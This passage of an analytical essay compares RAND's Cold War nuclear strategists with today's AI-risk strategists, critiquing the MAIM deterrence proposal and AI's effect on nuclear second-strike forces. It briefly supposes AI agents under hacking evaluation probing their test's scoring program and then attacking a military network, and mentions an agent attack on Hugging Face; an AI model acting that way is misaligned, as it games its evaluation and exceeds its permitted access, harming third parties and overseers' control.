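Before 1961 each service received a share of the defence budget and largely decided how to spend it, so the Air Force could plan its missiles with little regard to how many the Navy was putting on submarines. Hitch introduced the Planning, Programming and Budgeting System, which RAND's economists had worked out in the 1950s. It grouped weapons by purpose and projected their costs several years ahead. Bombers, land-based missiles and Polaris submarines went into one programme for nuclear retaliation, so McNamara could ask which of them would deliver the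 most surviving warheads for the next billion dollars. This applied systems analysis to the whole department, and the Pentagon kept a version of the budgeting system for more than half a century.

The system gave civilians a way to refuse weapons that officers wanted. In December 1962 McNamara cancelled Skybolt, an air-launched missile for B-52 bombers, because his analysts thought it expensive, inaccurate and unnecessary. The decision infuriated both the Air Force and the British government, which had planned to rely on Skybolt for its own nuclear force, and Kennedy had to offer Britain Polaris missiles instead. This hardly looks like analysts justifying what politicians already wanted. McNamara also resisted the B-70, a new bomber that the Air Force and powerful members of Congress supported, though Eisenhower had already cut that programme back.

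The number of missiles is better evidence for Kuklick. McNamara settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles, far fewer than the Air Force wanted. According to the journalist David Halberstam in *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), White House staff thought fewer than half as many would be enough. McNamara agreed, but told Kennedy that he couldn't take a smaller number to Congress "without getting murdered". If this account is right, McNamara chose the number for political reasons and the calculations justified it afterwards. Still, a Secretary without his own analysts would have found it harder to resist a much larger request.

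Philip Zelikow, who had studied nuclear strategy under Kaufmann, doubts that either presidents or theorists did most to shape nuclear policy. In the roundtable by Hymans and colleagues, he gives more weight to the armed services, national laboratories and private companies. His main example is the accurate missile with several separately aimed warheads, which he calls the most destabilising development of the period. It came largely from a fairly small group of scientists and officers, some fascinated by what new guidance systems could do. These missiles overturned Schelling's argument for high limits, so in this case the theorists had to respond to a strategic change that engineers had made.

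The civilians also changed how people talked. A reviewer for The New York Review of Books noted how lightly the formulas for deterrence, counterforce and limited war rolled "off the tongues of both generals and statesmen". A shared vocabulary can affect policy, since an official who thinks in terms of first and second strikes will at least ask whether a weapon would survive an attack. But officers could also use the new words to defend old requests, as the Air Force did with "counterforce".

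### How far outside was RAND?

Zelikow's emphasis on institutions raises the awkward question of how separate RAND was from the Air Force. The Air Force funded RAND, whose staff had clearances and depended on Air Force estimates during the missile gap. But Ellsberg writes in his memoir that officers carefully guarded the war plans from civilians, including senior officials. RAND's strategists often knew a bomber's range and a missile's expected accuracy without knowing what SAC intended to do with them.

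The Air Force was also most receptive to ideas that helped it. Kaufmann wanted to spare cities for humane reasons, but in Kaplan's account, General Thomas White, the Air Force chief of staff, liked his counterforce briefing partly because the Navy's early Polaris missiles were too inaccurate to hit much besides cities. If the United States mainly needed to destroy Soviet forces, it needed the Air Force's bombers and missiles, and the Navy's submarines could not replace them.

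RAND did tell the Air Force things it did not want to hear, most clearly in Paxson's bombing study and the base study. The Air Force kept funding its research after both, which suggests it valued, or at least tolerated, some independence. A private company hoping to sell bombers to the same officers could hardly have published either result.

This tolerance had limits, and in 1959 the Air Force froze RAND's budget. Unwelcome findings were probably not the only reason, because the Eisenhower administration was holding down defence spending and the Air Force also resented RAND's work for other parts of the Pentagon. But the freeze showed that the Air Force could use its funding to put pressure on RAND's researchers without censoring their reports. A few years later, it helped pay for a large expansion of the Vietnam interviews after the findings began to make air power look effective.

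Relations worsened when former RAND staff at the Pentagon began cutting the Air Force's programmes. In 1963 White, by then retired, attacked the "pipe-smoking, tree-full-of-owls" type of defence intellectual in the *Saturday Evening Post*. RAND meanwhile looked for more work from civilian offices in the Pentagon and elsewhere in government, which made it less dependent on the Air Force and gave the Air Force another reason to distrust it.

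## A present-day test: deterring rivals from building superintelligence

The best-known deterrence theory to come out of the AI-risk community draws openly on RAND's civilian strategists. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) cite Kahn and say that superintelligence, like nuclear war, requires "thinking about the unthinkable". Their central proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states sabotage any rival that tries to dominate through AI. MAIM is a good test of today's outsiders because defence analysts at RAND and people close to AI safety both criticised it within a month. The test is imperfect because only Hendrycks, of the three, came to strategy through worry about AI catastrophe.

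### How MAIM would work

The argument starts from fully automated AI research, which the paper calls an "intelligence recursion". Suppose a company has an AI that does research at 100 times human speed, and runs 10,000 copies of it. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, the company would get through a decade of AI development in a year. A country that started with a small lead might end up with an enormous one, along with weapons its rivals could not counter. Or it might lose control of the AI, which could be just as bad for its rivals. Either way, they have a reason to stop the project.

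Hendrycks and his co-authors think that they could. The largest AI projects depend on huge data centres, which nobody can currently defend against hypersonic missiles. Putting one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. A rival could also sabotage the site during construction. The paper sets out a ladder of possible attacks:

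1. **Espionage**, such as reading a company's internal messages.
2. **Covert sabotage**, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often.
3. **Open cyberattacks** on a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. **Physical attacks** on data centres or power stations, which the authors think are probably unnecessary.
5. **Wider hostilities**, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

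If every superpower expects its rivals to climb this ladder, none should bid for dominance. To keep the arrangement stable, the authors want states to explain the ladder to one another, build data centres far from cities, agree not to fortify them and eventually allow inspections. They see the standoff as a way to gain time and don't expect it to last for decades.

The paper is strongest in its response to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which had suggested a Manhattan Project for advanced AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that satellites would easily spot the site, that it would be vulnerable to attack, and that China would not wait quietly for the project to succeed. Wohlstetter's team had asked similar questions about the vulnerability of the bomber bases.

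It is less clear whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation. The paper says that MAIM "already describes" relations between the superpowers, but TIME's shorter version of the argument, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, says only that it "will become the default regime". A government could believe the forecast without liking the recommendation.

### Is it like nuclear deterrence?

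The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side can absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker. MAD relies on the threat of retaliation, whereas under MAIM a state attacks before its rival has harmed it. Mazarr objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD", which depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first.

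Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that MAIM is pre-emption. They say the parallel with MAD was meant to help explain the idea, and they compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The original paper mentions a closer case: in the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It decided against an attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

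The paper also compares MAIM to the ABM Treaty, which is a better analogy. The authors want states to leave their data centres exposed, much as the treaty left cities exposed to missiles. This would reassure rivals if a data centre is like a missile defence, in that it might help its owner disarm everyone else, but it would tempt them to attack if a data centre is more like a row of bombers on a runway. RAND warned in 1956 about forces that were powerful and unprotected, and an advanced AI project could be both.

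Exposure also conflicts with the paper's recommendation that companies protect their models from terrorists and small hostile states. MAIM works better if Chinese or American spies can get in, but it would be hard to design security that admits them and keeps the others out.

### Credibility, red lines and warning

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, all of RAND, answered the paper in "Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage" (2025). Their first objection, as Mazarr restates it, is that the threat isn't believable, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that the attacker would have to fear retaliation. In 2018 the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a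 nuclear strike. China's leaders could decide they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, because a government that expects a rival to dominate it will consider sabotage even without a theory of it. They have a point, but a theory under which governments should prepare such attacks, and leave their own data centres vulnerable to them, could make the attacks more likely.

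The critics also doubt that anyone could tell when to attack. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, which Wildeford and Delaney call a "salami slicing problem". Hendrycks and Khoja suggest an intelligence recursion as the red line and argue that a vague line can still deter. The United States has never said exactly how much damage from a cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has brought down the American power grid with one.

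This is a good answer to anyone who thinks deterrence needs exact thresholds. But everyone would know if the grid went down, whereas a rival may not be able to tell whether a recursion has begun, because a company that automates 30 per cent of its research one year and 50 per cent the next does nothing that looks like the start of a war.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argued that reliably observing a rival's programme is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. It was published in AI Frontiers, a magazine whose editor-in-chief is Hendrycks. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI-risk organisations, objected that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections expect a recursion to take months to years.

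Hendrycks and Khoja do better on attribution. Wildeford and Delaney had pointed out that a nuclear power knows who attacked it, while AI could make the source of an attack very hard to trace. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage does the same damage whoever is behind it, so the fear of it can deter even if nobody identifies the saboteur. They are right about the damage, but a victim that has to guess might retaliate against the wrong country.

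Secrecy also conflicts with another part of the plan. The original paper recommends sabotage that looks like ordinary bad luck, and notes that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide it. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want to use early attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, and an attack can't do that if the rival's engineers blame faulty chips.

The RAND authors worried most about how this would affect a crisis. They feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough, with poor information and a strong reason to act early. Better computer security could make this worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would be left.

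### The hurdles a saboteur must clear

Wohlstetter's test for a retaliatory force also applies to sabotage, because a saboteur must succeed at several steps in a row. The probabilities below are invented.

| Hurdle | Chance of clearing it | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Have access and weapons ready | 90% | 90% |
| Recognise the danger in time | 60% | 54% |
| Get an order to attack from leaders who fear retaliation | 50% | 27% |
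| Get through the defences | 70% | 19% |
| Stop the project for long enough to matter | 60% | 11% |

A country can improve its chances on the last two hurdles by attacking more than once. Three independent attempts would raise the overall chance of success from 11 to about 22 per cent. But more attempts can never raise it above 27 per cent, because a government that doesn't notice the danger, or is too frightened to act, won't use any of its weapons. A bomber force, by contrast, could lose some aircraft at each stage and still get others through.

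A 22 per cent chance of sabotage might not deter a country from racing to build superintelligence. Brodie thought in 1946 that a good chance of retaliation would be enough to deter an attacker, but he was writing about the loss of cities. Suppose that the leading country values winning the race at 100 points, giving up at zero, and having its project wrecked at −20. If *p* is the chance of sabotage, racing is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 100 − 120*p*, on average, so racing is better than giving up unless *p* is above 83 per cent. If the punishment were instead a nuclear attack, valued at −2,000 points, racing would be worth 100 − 2,100*p*, and a chance of about 5 per cent would deter the country.

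Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr made this point without the arithmetic, arguing that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, because the leading country would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose safer research methods. In the example, spending 30 points on protection lowers the threshold from 83 to 58 per cent, but the protection would also make sabotage less likely to succeed. A government that took seriously the chance of losing control of its own AI would value the prize at much less than 100 and would be easier to deter.

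Delaney later estimated the chances himself in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which splits the argument into three claims, each depending on the one before. It gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that China would then sabotage American AI development badly enough to delay it by six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 per cent chance that all three claims hold.

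Delaney describes this 25 per cent as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. But his second claim already includes such a delay, so on his own figures the chance of a delay is at least 42 per cent. The 25 per cent is the chance that the United States also gives way. He offers the numbers as personal judgments, and whether the United States would give way is especially hard to judge. President Trump has said, "Whoever wins AI wins." Kluth quotes the remark in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* while comparing the race to a game of chicken.

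### Could an AI lead defeat nuclear deterrence?

The case for sabotage is strongest if superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. Aschenbrenner says in *Situational Awareness* that it could. Goldstein and Salib (2025) write in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that he expects superintelligent AI to find an enemy's nuclear weapons with advanced sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest more tentatively that AI might produce a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can't hide, or locate every mobile missile launcher.

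Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined the idea in *Foreign Affairs* and later in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation close to the AI-risk community. They describe three ways an attacker could defeat a second strike: destroy the weapons, cut the communications that carry the launch order, or shoot down the missiles.

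Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite images of wakes, but the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker would have to find every submarine.

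Mobile missile launchers are easier to find, because AI is good at searching huge numbers of images for a known type of truck. But the defender can respond cheaply by hanging netting over roads, building decoys or driving the launchers faster. None of these requires AI as good as the attacker's.

The attacker's main difficulty is finding nearly every launcher at once. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each. On average five survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 is less than 1 in 100. Even with a 99 per cent chance for each launcher, the chance of destroying all of them is only about 37 per cent. This assumes that the outcomes for different launchers are independent, which they might not be. A new detection method could expose all of them, and a decoy that fools the attacker's detection system once could fool it everywhere.

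Some American planners would still care a great deal about reducing the number of surviving enemy missiles from 50 to five. Winter-Levy says that official policy has long aimed to limit the damage from a nuclear war, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Most academics who study deterrence think the difference hardly matters to a sane leader. Missile defence makes the question more pressing, since it might stop the last few missiles, but Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

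Cyberattacks on command networks are the hardest to assess. They might delay an order to retaliate, but British submarines carry sealed instructions for use if the government has been destroyed. The attacker couldn't test the malware on the real network without risking discovery, and couldn't rehearse the whole attack. A president who ordered it would be risking the country on an AI system's report that it had found every weapon.

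Winter-Levy and Lalwani make an exception for very fast AI progress. If AI improves faster than the threatened country can adapt, there could be a "window of vulnerability" in which an attack might work. Other countries would notice if a rival filled the oceans with sensors, but they might not notice if it suddenly got much better at analysing data it already had. At times between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough to destroy them all.

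The exception is plausible. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects AI to improve much faster within a year or two as it takes over AI research. He headed safety at the American government's main AI agency until 2026. Armed forces would still need time to test and trust a new capability, but a frightened rival may not count on that delay.

The fear of being disarmed could be dangerous even if Aschenbrenner is wrong. Goldstein and Salib think a threatened country might let lower-ranking commanders launch its weapons, or build a system that fires them automatically. Either step would make the country harder to disarm, but it would also make an accidental war more likely.

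### Protecting AI projects instead

By 2026, RAND's researchers had moved from criticism to proposing alternatives. Mazarr proposed a "Resilient Equilibrium", under which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch foreign progress closely, keep up in AI, and disperse, hide and harden its data centres. Mueller, who also co-wrote the original critique, published a related plan with Frelinger, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They draw on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry, and also want to make the AI industry harder to disrupt.

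These plans follow the base study's advice to protect whatever the enemy is tempted to attack, which makes them nearly the opposite of MAIM. But unlike a surviving bomber, which can only punish the attacker, an AI project that survives an attack might go on to produce a decisive advantage. Protecting data centres is therefore safe only if a lead in AI wouldn't let a country disarm a nuclear rival.

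Mazarr thinks superintelligence can't give one country control over the rest, at least not suddenly, because he expects it to arrive through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields. He may be right, but this is a forecast about AI, and his training in strategy gives him no special authority on it. If Christiano's forecast is closer to the truth, the case for Mazarr's plan is much weaker.

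*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* tries to repair MAIM by extending it with ideas from older proposals for international control of AI. The dispute was still open in October 2026, when *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cited opposing views of MAIM and a RAND working paper on the risks of preventive attack.

### Old mistakes and who caught them

Among the historical mistakes, Vietnam is the closest match to MAIM, whose escalation ladder is a form of graduated pressure. Hendrycks and Khoja want the attacks to "communicate rising discomfort", much as American officials wanted the bombing to do in 1965. MAIM also often involves compellence, because a country that is already racing would have to stop. Such a threat fails if the target wants the prize more than it fears the damage, as Hanoi did. The RAND authors noticed this problem, pointing out that a country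 whose project is sabotaged loses little more than one that gives up.

MAIM also shares a weakness with the missile gap forecasts, which treated a theory of Soviet aims as evidence of Soviet plans. Hendrycks and Khoja write that "we should assume" Chinese analysts are as alert to the importance of superintelligence as American ones. Mazarr says most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Delaney, who works at an AI policy institute, likewise writes that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that current methods will lead to superintelligence.

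Professional strategists were quickest to see the danger of a hair trigger, which Schelling and Wohlstetter had made central to nuclear strategy. Wildeford and Delaney acknowledge that some of their own points build on the RAND commentary. But other outsiders added new arguments. Abecassis's objection about speed depended on knowing how AI might automate AI research. A writer on the forum LessWrong argued in *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium. Goldstein, a philosopher who once worked at Hendrycks's own centre, and Salib, a law professor, questioned Aschenbrenner's claim and then asked military and AI experts to assess it properly.

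The critics needed no security clearance to do any of this, whereas outsiders in 1960 could not dispute the secret missile estimates. But the critics had fewer figures to examine than the Air Staff had when it checked the base study. Neither the paper's chapter on deterrence nor the reply to its critics estimates how many sites an attacker would have to hit or how long each kind of attack would delay a project.

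## How much standing the precedent can support

Officials could listen to MAIM's critics with little risk, because anyone could read the objections and judge them. It is harder to say when officials should follow advice they can't check themselves. That depends on whether someone else already knows better, how far technical knowledge helps with strategy, who would catch a mistake, and what the advisers stand to gain.

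### Who had experience of nuclear war

People who defend the civilian strategists often repeat a retort. Wang's *The Logic of Nuclear Exchange and the Refinement of American Deterrence Strategy* attributes it, without citing a source, to an unnamed 29-year-old "Whiz Kid", one of the young analysts McNamara brought to the Pentagon, who ended an argument over nuclear plans by saying, "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." Other writers attribute the line to Alain Enthoven, but he had turned thirty before McNamara took office in January 1961. The story seems to go back to Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon*, which came out about twenty years later. Enthoven may well have said something of the kind, but the exact words are doubtful.

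The physicists Prager and Kaptanoglu (2022) made the same argument more politely in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, writing that on nuclear war "we are all arm-chair generals". That is true, but people who lack experience of something can still know very different amounts about it. SAC's officers knew how long a crew took to get a bomber into the air. Enthoven had spent four years at RAND and knew how to compare the costs of weapons. The retort is a good answer to a general who expects to win the argument by rank, but it is not a reason to believe Enthoven.

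*Defense*, Time's profile of Enthoven at 32, has a better-documented version of his view. He told the Naval War College that planners should ask "what's right, not who's right". By that principle, officials should judge his own arguments on their merits and not defer to him either. The Whiz Kids did not always apply this principle evenly. According to Time, they often took officers' appeals to "experience" to mean "emotion".

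A calculation about the Soviet army is the best example of this principle. *The Other Legacy of Robert McNamara* (Rej, 2016) recounts how McNamara's analysts noticed that a million American troops supported 16 combat divisions, while about two million Soviet troops supposedly supported 175. The Americans had 62,500 troops per division and the Soviets about 11,400. Either the US Army was extremely wasteful or a Soviet division was much smaller than an American one. Anyone could check this reasoning without having been to war. But the civilians weren't the first to raise the question. In a 1986 interview with the Boston broadcaster WGBH, Enthoven said that General Maxwell Taylor had asked much the same question in the late 1950s, as had Nitze and Kaufmann.

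Many in the Air Force thought the civilians were talking about things they didn't understand. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Deterrent Dialogue* (1963) complained that many people had come to the debate "long on words and short on knowledge". General White's attack on defence intellectuals the same year was more personal. Rej quotes him doubting that these young professors and mathematicians had "sufficient worldliness or motivation to stand up to the kind of enemy we face".

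White had his own stake in the matter. As chief of staff, he had defended the B-70 bomber in testimony and compared missiles to the Maginot Line, the fixed French defences that the German army went around in 1940. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Just What the Air Force Needed* remarked that "predominantly nonmilitary men" had chosen to rely on missiles, and reported that White challenged some of their basic ideas. Enthoven later recommended cutting the B-70, which Time thought would save about $10 billion. Still, "worldliness" is a fair name for what American planners lacked when they tried to guess how much bombing Hanoi would endure. But White gave officials no way to tell which professors had it, and several of the people who escalated the war in Vietnam had military experience.

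Officers also disagreed among themselves. In *Military Vs. Civilian*, Enthoven (2024) defends the decision to buy the Navy's F-4 fighter instead of the Air Force's F-105, which was designed mainly to deliver nuclear weapons. The Air Force fought to keep its own plane, but he says many of its pilots privately agreed that the F-4 was better for a non-nuclear war. Readers have only his word for what the pilots said. If he is right, deferring to the Air Force would have meant siding with its leaders against many of its own pilots.

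### What has changed since 1946

Brodie had hardly any scholarship on nuclear deterrence to defer to in 1946, and Schelling still found the literature thin in 1960. By contrast, ACOUP's *Collections* (2022), a history blog's guide to nuclear deterrence, describes it as one of the most studied and theorised ideas in the modern world. The guide adds that members of the public tend to assume they are the first to notice that some of deterrence theory's conclusions look absurd. An AI researcher who proposes a theory of deterrence today has much less excuse than Brodie for starting from scratch.

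However, as ACOUP concedes, a theory can be wrong even if many clever people have studied it, and nobody has tested this one in a nuclear war. Who counts as an expert in the field is also disputed. In letters to The New York Review of Books, the historian Gregg Herken defended his book *Counsels of War* against Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government. Zuckerman did not accept Brodie and the RAND strategists as experts, and in Herken's view reserved the word for a handful of scientists like himself who knew "the hard nuclear realities". A RAND analyst who co-wrote the base study also wrote in to rebut Zuckerman's charge that RAND's analysts had been isolated "instant experts". On that study, at least, the rebuttal is more convincing than the charge, since the team drew heavily on officers' help.

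Everyone knows roughly as little about superintelligence as Brodie's readers knew about nuclear weapons in 1946, or less, because there has been no equivalent of Hiroshima to reason from. Deterrence scholars know more about how threats fail, and AI researchers know more about what the technology can do, but neither group has seen how a government behaves when it thinks a rival is about to build something that could disarm it.

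This is a good argument for listening to AI-risk strategists, and for expecting them to have read the deterrence literature first, but not for deferring to them. Michael Howard, a British military historian, thought that scholars had a duty to join the nuclear debate of the 1980s. According to *Sir Michael Howard and the 1980s Nuclear Strategy Debate*, he wanted them to supply historical context, ask difficult questions and expose fallacies. Scholars can do all of this without anyone taking their conclusions on trust.

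### Judging experts from outside

Officials who can't follow the technical argument still have to decide whom to believe. In 1962 a civilian consultant to President Kennedy, almost certainly Kissinger, briefed the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, on the administration's military ideas. The consultant recalled in an article in Time that Adenauer interrupted to ask how he knew this was true. He answered that a general had briefed him, and Adenauer asked whether the general had worn a uniform.

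Military service is poor evidence that a nuclear doctrine will work, but a novice needs some basis for judging it. In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman described five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between experts who disagree. The table applies them to both groups.

| Evidence | Civilian strategists, about 1960 | AI-risk strategists today |
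|---|---|---|
| How well they argue and answer critics | Well on bomber bases, but secrecy hid many of the figures | Often well, and in public |
| Whether other experts agree | Many did on the missile gap, using the same faulty estimates | They disagree about how fast AI will improve and what to do |
| Training and reputation | Mostly in economics, mathematics and physics | Mostly in computing, forecasting and philosophy |
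| Interests | The Air Force paid most of them | AI companies and a few donors pay most of them |
| Past record | Good on bases, poor on Soviet missile numbers | None on superintelligence, little on foreign policy |

Goldman pointed out that agreement among experts adds little if they all copied one source. He thought track records could be especially useful. A novice who can't check an astronomer's calculations can still see whether a predicted eclipse happens.

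AI-risk strategists can earn trust in the same way, and some publish dated forecasts of AI progress. But someone who is usually right about when AI systems will write good software may have no idea whether China would attack an American data centre. Officials can't easily test that second kind of forecast, because they would have to wait for an attack.

### Trespassing

In "Epistemic Trespassing" (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne says experts trespass when they judge questions in a field where they lack the relevant evidence or skills. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later made unfounded claims about vitamin C as a treatment for disease. Ballantyne doesn't think experts should always keep to their own fields, because many important questions draw on several. But he thinks people who have mastered only one of those fields should be much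 less confident about their answers.

AI strategy is a question of this kind, and the professionals can also make judgments outside their fields. Hendrycks does so when he predicts what Beijing will do, and Mazarr does so when he forecasts the pace of AI.

Charles Hitch was sure that economists' skills carried over to war. "Military and other government officials possess no such conceptual framework," he wrote in a 1958 paper that Rej quotes. He had some reason to be. In 1955 he had asked whether extra air defences should go to undefended targets or to those that already had some. Game theory suggested strengthening the defended targets, although intuition favours the undefended ones.

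An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a country has a port worth 10 points and a factory worth 4, and the enemy can attack only one of them. Each anti-aircraft battery halves the chance that an attack succeeds. The port already has one battery, so the country would lose 5 points on average if the enemy attacked the port, and 4 if it attacked the undefended factory.

- If a second battery goes to the factory, the enemy attacks the port, and the country loses 5 points.
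- If it goes to the port, an attack there would cost only 2.5 points. The enemy attacks the factory, and the country loses 4.

Officers had not learned to work this way, but they could follow the reasoning once someone showed it to them. The example also shows a limit to the economist's skill. If the enemy values the factory more than the port, the second battery belongs at the factory, and an economist has no special way to find out what the enemy values.

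The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans offer a more encouraging account of outsiders. They distinguish *contributory expertise*, the ability to do the work of a field, from *interactional expertise*, the ability to discuss that work competently with the people who do it. Collins had spent about thirty years studying physicists who search for gravitational waves. In a 2006 test, he and one of the physicists answered the same written questions, and nine researchers in the field tried to tell which answers were the physicist's. Seven couldn't decide, and the other two picked Collins's.

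On this account, Wohlstetter's team needed to understand pilots, engineers and intelligence officers well enough to use what they knew and notice inconsistencies in it, but didn't need to know how to fly a B-47. They spent nearly three years doing that. AI-risk strategists could acquire the same kind of expertise in defence planning, and some probably have, but it takes long contact with people who do the work, not just reading about the missile gap.

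### Lewis's complaint

Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear weapons scholar who founded Arms Control Wonk, has complained that one group of newcomers, the *effective altruists*, had not learned enough. Effective altruists try to work out where money and effort will do the most good, and many of them worry about AI. On a podcast after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Lewis said their work on nuclear risk was as misguided as SAC's original approach to nuclear weapons. He thought correcting it would take an outreach effort the size of RAND.

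He compared the effective altruists to SAC and deterrence scholars to RAND, whereas people who use the precedent to support outsiders do the reverse. Because both sides can claim RAND's role, the comparison is a poor way to settle which of them understands the subject.

Lewis was mainly explaining why his field struggles to raise money. Donors can understand in a minute why mosquito nets save lives, but deterrence takes much longer to explain, and most people start with mistaken ideas about it. He did not identify a particular error in the effective altruists' work. When community members discussed his remarks online, some objected that they were less credulous than he supposed, and one said that specialist knowledge improves people's forecasts surprisingly little.

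Lewis joined the discussion and softened a good deal. He said he did not consider their work amateurish and was happy the community existed. He now put much of the blame on specialists like himself, who had failed to give the community good data. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he also said that his field uses jargon to exclude outsiders.

His second thoughts are more useful than his original complaint. If the newcomers had been incapable of understanding deterrence, officials would have had a reason to ignore them, but if they mainly lacked good data and someone to explain the field, the remedy is to work with them. Neither account is a reason to defer to the newcomers on nuclear strategy.

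### What AI researchers know that strategists need

Strategists need some knowledge about AI that only people who study AI systems can provide. Kokotajlo's testimony to the Senate followed an attack on Hugging Face by a group of AI agents. Suppose the next such attack hit a Chinese military network, and began when agents being tested on their hacking ability tried to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

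Chinese officials would probably look for a political motive, as officials in Washington did after the attack at Pleiku in 1965. If the company that ran the test took a week to realise that its own agents were to blame, the American government could deny responsibility in good faith and be wrong. Deterrence theory allows for accidents and for commanders who disobey orders. But a strategist who didn't know how people train and test AI systems probably wouldn't think of an attack that began as an attempt to understand a scoring program.

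When the question is why a group of agents attacked a server, officials who can't interpret the records should generally defer to AI researchers who can, as long as some of those researchers are independent of the company involved. But AI researchers are no better qualified than anyone else to judge whether China's leaders would believe the explanation, and they are less qualified than people who have spent their careers studying the Chinese government.

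### Who would catch the mistakes

RAND's strategists had secret data, clearances and blunt colleagues. Those advantages helped in their work on bomber bases but not on Soviet missiles, where everyone was using the same estimates. With Gouré's interviews, the advantages worked too slowly.

Competition between offices offered another check. Kent, a serving brigadier general at the time, recalls that Harold Brown, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, had him analyse every kind of programme that might limit the damage from a nuclear attack on the United States. A rivalry developed between Brown's office and Hitch's systems analysts. A Secretary who received calculations from two rival offices had a better chance of finding errors than one who received a single set.

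It also helped when the figures were public, because a journalist could then correct a claim with simple subtraction. Time reported that cancelling the Skybolt missile had saved $3 billion, but that extra Minuteman missiles to replace it cost $1 billion, leaving a net saving of $2 billion.

AI companies today have the best data about their own systems, but they keep much of it secret and have commercial reasons to present it favorably. On forums such as LessWrong, criticism is quick and often as blunt as anything at RAND, but the critics usually can't see the companies' data, and nobody has to answer them. An outside investigator with access to a company's records could combine independent judgment with inside information. It would be reassuring if officials could count on such an investigation after every serious incident.

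RAND itself now brings the different kinds of expert together. With Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, it produced *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The contributors are specialists in international relations, defence and AI, and they disagree sharply.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the uncertain period before AGI is the dangerous time, because governments may misjudge one another's progress. So a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks speed is the danger because it makes companies and countries cut corners. He expected AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. The editors suggest that the dispute may depend on whether competition makes openness less likely, a question that neither political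 science nor computer science can settle alone.

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts in the same volume that AGI could make a disarming nuclear strike reliable, for much the same reasons as Winter-Levy and Lalwani. He worries more that AGI will help individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons. Karl Mueller accepts that a disarming strike may be a fantasy but points out that leaders who believe in it could still start a war, a risk that a government might underestimate if it heard only from Fearon.

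The volume is a less severe test than a murder board. The editors did not give the authors common definitions of AGI or of a race, so some of the disagreement may be about words. They edited the papers only lightly, so readers could see the disagreements, but nobody had to resolve them.

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI: a way of living with AI systems that leaves people meaningfully in charge of their lives, and enough stability among rival powers to establish it. AI-risk researchers usually worry most about control of the technology, and strategists about stability among states. If Predd and colleagues are right that each depends on the other, a government can't hand the whole problem to either group.

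### A game that needs both kinds of knowledge

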